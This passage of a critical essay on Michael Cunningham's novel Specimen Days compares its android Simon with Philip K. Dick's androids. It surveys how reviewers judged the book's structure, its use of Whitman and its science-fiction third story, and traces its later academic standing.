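The two novels also treat art differently. The guardians at Kathy's school collect the children's pictures and poems to show that they have souls. Simon's recitations couldn't show the same about him, because Whitman wrote the poems and Lowell programmed them into him. How he treats Catareen is better evidence of whether he feels.

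Rose considers *Specimen Days* by far the more optimistic book, because the simulos run from their fate and science cannot control what it has made. Simon's escape supports her view, but only as optimism about one android's chances. Marcus ran the same risk and died, and nothing suggests that the law has changed by the time Simon rides away.

After Rose's review appeared, Mary Elkins of Stockport wrote to the London Review of Books to say she was disappointed that a discussion of dreaming simulos had not mentioned Philip K. Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968). In Dick's novel, the bounty hunter Rick Deckard must find and kill six androids who look human but cannot feel empathy. Duranti and colleagues think Simon follows Dick's precedent. *Furthering My Education* makes the fullest comparison. It notes that both novels have a ruined Earth, fugitives who seek out their makers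 and a society determined to exterminate them, and argues that Cunningham turned Dick's villain into a hero who acquires the empathy that Dick's androids never achieve. The essay is careless in places, calling the Nadians "Nebulans", but the reversal it describes is clear in Cunningham's novel.

The extent of the reversal depends on how one reads Dick. The essay quotes the critic Christopher Sims, who thinks the real danger in Dick's novel comes from humans who lose their empathy by enslaving androids without guilt. On that reading, Dick already partly sympathized with the androids, and Cunningham develops a sympathy he found in the earlier book.

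The two societies differ more clearly in what they need to find out. Another critic in the essay, Carl Freedman, says that Dick's main theme is the practical difficulty of telling human beings from one kind of object. Deckard needs a test to identify his targets, and his measures involuntary reactions to questions about cruelty, on the assumption that only humans have empathy. In "Like Beauty", Simon is fairly easy to identify because he breaks into verse. The difficulty is deciding what anyone may do to him, and Deckard's test wouldn't help with that. Simon would probably pass it, since he starts to shut down at the prospect of hurting someone, but this would show only that the reaction Lowell built into him works well.

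## How critics received the book

Most reviewers in 2005 wrote less about the android Simon's soul than about whether Cunningham should have written the book. In its 1 June issue, Kirkus Reviews called it his finest novel. One review excerpted on the site Book Marks dismisses the three stories as "gratuitous and pretentious blather".

### A second *The Hours*?

Slate's reviewer criticized *Specimen Days* for resembling *The Hours*, which also has three stories set in three periods and built around a dead writer. The novelist Laila Lalami reprinted the passage in *Specimen Days, In Review*. It begins by quoting Cunningham from a 2003 interview: "What I must not do is write 'The Hours' again." The reviewer thought he had come very close, and that he now did badly most of what he had once done well, calling the new book "at once underimagined and overdetermined". The reviewer also suspected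 that borrowing a great dead writer had become a sign of novelists' anxiety about whether high literature still mattered much.

The Kirkus reviewer, whom BookBrowse names as Bruce Allen, noticed the same method and found it "even more brilliantly employed". He and Slate's reviewer agree that Cunningham reused his plan, so their disagreement must be about something else.

Others denied that he had repeated himself. The Toronto Star called the complaints of "retread" unfair, since Cunningham "genre-hops" from historical fiction to thriller to science fiction. An essay in Boston Review contrasts the "somber, fugue-like unity" of *The Hours* with the "experimental purée of tofu, capers, and raspberry sauce" of *Specimen Days*. Mn Artists (2005) described him as "a writer anxious to steer clear of his own influence". Critics thus accused Cunningham both of copying *The Hours* and of trying to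 get away from it. Each charge is partly true, because he kept that novel's structure but changed nearly everything in it.

Cunningham also changed the order of telling, as Harrison points out. The stories in *The Hours* alternate, so a reader is always comparing the three women. In *Specimen Days* each story finishes before the next begins, and the reader has to remember the earlier ones. LA Weekly's reviewer thought this left "too many full stops and new starts" for the book to have the depth and wholeness of a novel. The reviewer granted that the characters improve from story to story, with Simon rising from a ghost in a machine to a nearly sentient machine, but called these "leaps up the karmic ladder" rather than character development. Hurley put the complaint in the title of a blog post, arguing that Cunningham should have sold off each novella and then written "a real book".

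The favourable reviewers mostly admired the risk Cunningham took. Publishers Weekly wrote on 6 June that the novel sometimes seems ready to collapse under its ambition, "but thrillingly, it never does". Sherri Hallgren, in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, thought the novel was overloaded but that its audacity paid off. The A.V. Club considered whether Cunningham was a one-trick pony, then decided that he had invented his own literary form. The Los Angeles Times Book Review, as quoted by the bookseller City Lights, credited his "unique moral vision" with uniting the novel's three parts.

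In *Three Thrilling Tales, One Gorgeous Arc*, a rave for the New York Observer, David Thomson (2005) promised readers "three novels in one" and predicted that they would want to start again as soon as they finished. But he conceded that the "mere condition of a common binding" leaves readers "helplessly prone" to look for links. If so, spotting the same bowl in all three stories doesn't prove that they form a single novel.

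Harrison, who disliked where the book ended up, makes a better argument for treating the novellas as one work. He observes that the child bomber in the second story would be incomprehensible to readers who hadn't just spent a hundred pages inside Lucas's head, feeling his desperate need to make adults understand. Harrison calls this "characterisation-by-association" and finds it unsettling because it brings the reader close to sympathy with the bombings. If Cunningham had sold the novellas separately, as Hurley suggests, the boy would be little more than a frightening voice on the telephone. The characters don't grow or change in the way LA Weekly wanted, but the second story does depend on the first.

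Several reviewers also compared the book to David Mitchell's *Cloud Atlas* (2004), another novel that moves through historical pastiche, crime and a science fiction dystopia. Laura Miller, in Salon, called the likeness "a spooky synchronicity", because Cunningham must have been finishing his book when Mitchell's came out. Paul Kincaid, in Strange Horizons, thought *Specimen Days* could be read as a smaller and less daring variation on *Cloud Atlas*. Harrison thought the two differed in voice, because Mitchell is a "master ventriloquist" and Cunningham tells all three stories in much the same "cool, clear voice". The uniform voice is a weakness in a writer trying out genres, though it helps the stories feel related.

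Harrison also suggested a comparison with Kim Stanley Robinson's *The Years of Rice and Salt* (2002), in which the same souls return in different periods. His blog, coalescent, quotes an interview in which Cunningham said that "in this vast and dangerous world, one story just isn't enough". Cunningham joked that he would have to keep going until every sentence was a different story. One of Harrison's readers asked whether Cunningham would stop after writing *Cloud Atlas*.

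### Whether the book needs Whitman

Another reviewer on Book Marks calls the novel "a very bad book and a very brave one". The reviewer mainly complains that Whitman isn't really there, at least not in the "organic, dirt-and-grass way he believed in", because Cunningham is "a stargazer by nature" who can't keep his attention on what is under his feet. This may be a fair description of his prose, but it is an odd criticism of a novel that leaves Simon on the ground, reciting that he does not want the constellations any nearer.

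In Salon on 24 June 2005, Miller argued that the book has plenty of Whitman and would be better without him. She understood that Whitman refused to treat differences of sex, race and class as differences in worth, and that Cunningham was extending the same welcome to kinds of fiction that literary people look down on. But she thought the last two stories, which she called "exciting, fresh and important innovations", needed no such justification, and that Whitman was in practice "an emblem of cultural gravitas".

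She is right that a good thriller doesn't need a poet to justify it. But "The Children's Crusade" would not work without Whitman, because the boys need a text that tells them death is not real, and few other great poets would have served as well. "Like Beauty" could keep its chase, its alien and its spaceship without him, but Simon would lose his chief grievance against his maker.

*Books in Canada* argued more simply that Woolf, who reinvented the novel, suited Cunningham's prose, but that Whitman is "an ungainly role model" who presides over the stories "like an overzealous schoolteacher". One of the lessons, according to the reviewer, is that no one really dies. But the characters who insist on this most firmly are children with bombs strapped to them, so Cunningham is hardly recommending it as a moral. The reviewer's dislike of Whitman's appearances as a character is easier to defend.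 Even Rose, who admired the novel, counted them among its least successful moments, and Harrison compared the Whitman whom Lucas meets to "a sort of spiritual Santa".

The Boston Review essay criticizes the quotations themselves. It argues that Whitman built up his effects through long lines, layers and parallels, so a snippet loses most of what made the poem work. The essay calls the result "not Whitman channeled, but Whitman channel-surfed". This is accurate, and it also fits the story, in which a chip and a band of children break his poems into fragments. Knowing that Cunningham did this on purpose may not make the fragments any better to read.

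Rose gave the fullest defence, in the London Review of Books of 22 September 2005, calling the novel Cunningham's "most ambitious novel and, for me, his finest". She thinks the danger in Whitman's generosity extends to the nation, and that the novel is a way of measuring it. Whitman told his disciple Horace Traubel that he would rather anything happened than that America should "add one inch of territory to our domain by conquest". Yet in one poem he tours the globe "in America's name", and he wrote to Ralph Waldo Emerson of a country as unstoppable as nature, adding, "Let all defer." Rose was writing during the Iraq war, when she thought sharing one's values had become a cover for taking power. She notes that neo-conservatives had claimed Whitman in May 2003, as George W. Bush was declaring the war over. She thinks Whitman belongs in the book because he had the nation's good intentions and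 some of its appetite.

Her reading of the title is also relevant to the complaint about dirt and grass. She thinks Cunningham brings the ecstasy of the poetry "back to ground" by naming the novel after Whitman's prose book, which includes his notes from the war.

An essay in Boston Review uses the same prose book by Whitman to criticize Cunningham. Whitman took history seriously because he believed that the Civil War, terrible as it was, had ended slavery and saved the union on which he staked his hopes. Cunningham's misfits leave when things go wrong. "The materials are tragic," the essay concludes. "The treatment is not." The essayist blames Cunningham's habit of moving the point of view to a survivor, so that death always happens to someone else, and even sees Reagan-era cheerfulness in Simon's plan to ride to California.

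Rose read Simon's ride differently, as the myth of the rugged individual passed to an outcast and "shorn of its association with power". Her reading is more convincing, since Simon is a fugitive who expects that he and the horse may starve. The wider charge is harder to answer, because Catareen has been dead for only a few pages when Simon sets off, and the prose has already moved on to the mountains.

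Landon later suggested that some reviewers disliked the novel because they found Cunningham pessimistic and thought of Whitman only as an optimist. That may be true of some reviewers, but not of Boston Review, which found Cunningham too hopeful.

Harrison objects to Whitman's role on political grounds. He reads the novel as an argument that industry cut people off from the world, that progress has poisoned the present and that the only cure is to go back. He sees the poet as "a crutch" for thinking this without examining it. On his blog he said he was tempted to call the book "a simplistic overreaction to 9/11", though he allowed that this might be unkind. The old woman in the second story believes something like the argument Harrison describes, but she sends children out to kill for it. "In the Machine" does not make the nineteenth century look appealing, and Cunningham uses the theme park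 in the third story to mock nostalgia. Harrison could still point to the ending, in which a man on a horse rides away from everything people have built.

### "Like Beauty" as science fiction

Michel Faber, reviewing the novel for the Guardian in August 2005, thought it got worse as it went along. He called "In the Machine" "pitch-perfect", but found that "Like Beauty" suffered from "the usual demerits of mainstream science fiction", by which he meant speeches explaining how the future came about, made-up words such as "dermaslough", and more concern for concepts than for plausibility. He said Luke made wisecracks no child would make, and he called the finale "somewhat kitsch". But he admitted that the same story would have left him awestruck at fifteen, and he was not sure that growing out of such feelings was an improvement. Fourth Estate, Cunningham's British publisher, quoted another of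 his verdicts, that this was "by far the best gothic historical sci-fi cop thriller you'll ever read".

Harrison borrowed Faber's phrase about demerits for his review in *The New York Review of Science Fiction* in February 2006. Faber was tired of the genre's habits, but Harrison thought that Cunningham had reused old material without realising how old it was, so that his ruined, divided America felt like "unwitting reiteration rather than homage". SF Encyclopedia's *Cunningham, Michael*, last updated in September 2022, is blunter, calling this future "parched and exiguous" (dry and scanty). It blames the failure on "mainstream authors ignorant of" the techniques that science fiction writers had developed for suggesting a future.

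Cunningham had read a lot of science fiction as a boy and read more while preparing the novel, so ignorance of the genre is the least likely explanation for how thin his future is. An essayist in Boston Review credited him with knowing his sources and named several: Margaret Atwood for the fundamentalists, William Gibson for the remains of failed utopias, Samuel Delany for the intimacy between humans and lizard-like aliens, and *Frankenstein* for the search for a maker. The essayist interpreted the ancient Winnebago with its faded decals as a joke about how worn these ideas were, but was troubled that Cunningham seemed to have given up on imagining anything new and had even left global warming out of a story set so far ahead.

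Critics also disagreed about the details. Harrison found them either superficial, like the odd colours of the drinks and clothes, or embarrassing, like the child named Tomcruise, a detail Thomson enjoyed. Miller cited one of the drinks, a soothing "serotoninade" that is "the precise color of a swimming pool at night", as proof that Cunningham's descriptions rise above the genre's usual mechanical exposition. The phrase is lovely, but it describes only a colour, and Harrison presumably wanted to learn how the place worked.

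Critics also disagreed about the characters. Miller found that all three travellers had "nuanced, three-dimensional inner lives". Kincaid thought the Nadians were vivid and original, but found the cyborgs and spaceships less assured. OC Weekly's *A Drawn-out, Unbelievable Hours* argued that Cunningham "simply can't do futuristic fiction" and had given the lizard and the cyborg far less depth than the people in the earlier stories.

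The reception only partly fits the idea that literary and science fiction critics were each defending their own territory. Faber thought many reviewers in America treated the three genres as a descent "from the sublime to the ridiculous", and Landon later found many of them dismissing the novel as "slumming". But Paul Witcover, reviewing it for *SF Weekly*, called it "a masterpiece", and Harrison remarked that it was unusual for the specialist review to be more enthusiastic than the newspaper one.

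Tim Pratt, reviewing the book in the science fiction magazine *Locus* in December 2005, was wary because he had seen too many famous novelists "reinvent the wheel". Landon reports that Pratt decided Cunningham had mostly avoided this. Pratt conceded that the story was not "even remotely plausible" as science fiction, but thought it wasn't trying to be. He thought the aliens, mutants and space voyages worked as metaphors, "as long as you don't think too hard about the logistics". Kincaid had earlier taken a similar view, recommending the novel less for its science fiction than for what a mainstream writer could do with the genre.

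In 2011 Landon developed this defence into a theory. He argued that slipstream writers turn to science fiction when ordinary realism can't achieve what they want, so critics who judged *Specimen Days* by its aliens and rockets had missed its purpose. His clearest example is Octavia Butler's *Kindred*, a 1970s novel in which a modern Black woman finds herself on a Maryland plantation in 1819. Butler used time travel because it was the only way to have someone with a modern mind experience slavery. She had no interest in how it worked and said the book had "absolutely no science in it", and readers don't object to the lack of explanation.

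Cunningham has a comparable reason for using an android. Unlike Lucas, who has nobody to ask about his outbursts, Simon can question the man who caused his, and the chip does not have to be plausible for that purpose.

This answers the complaint about logistics, but not many of Faber and Harrison's other objections. Creaky speeches and a boy who talks like a Hollywood sidekick would be faults in any kind of novel. Harrison also tried reading the story as "mythic fantasy" and still found it predictable. Slipstream is also too hard to define to be much of a standard. Landon compares defining it to Justice Potter Stewart's remark about pornography, that he knew it when he saw it.

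### Later standing

Academics were slow to take an interest in the novel. Duranti, Mitrano and Tattoni published their forum on it in the Italian *RSA Journal* in September 2007, more than two years after the novel came out. Mousoutzanis's article followed in 2009, Jenzen's in 2010, Landon's in 2011 and Gürel's in 2014. These critics have focused more on how the book uses Whitman than on whether it succeeds, and they have drawn most of their material from the quotations that irritated reviewers.

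A reviewer of Cunningham's next novel, *By Nightfall* (2010), in the New York Review of Books of 9 December 2010 called *Specimen Days* his "wildest experiment", enjoyable but "an adventure too far". The reviewer found the new book, which follows one character in and around New York for a few days, "disconcertingly conventional", and thought that Woolf and Whitman lent their splendour to Cunningham's novels but inevitably made them look like "poor relations".

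Some of Cunningham's admirers still dislike the book. After reading everything he had published, the blogger at Stuck in a Book ranked *Specimen Days* last of nine and called it the only one of his novels they disliked. The blogger admitted to disliking both science fiction and historical fiction and to knowing nothing about Whitman, but enjoyed the part set in the present.
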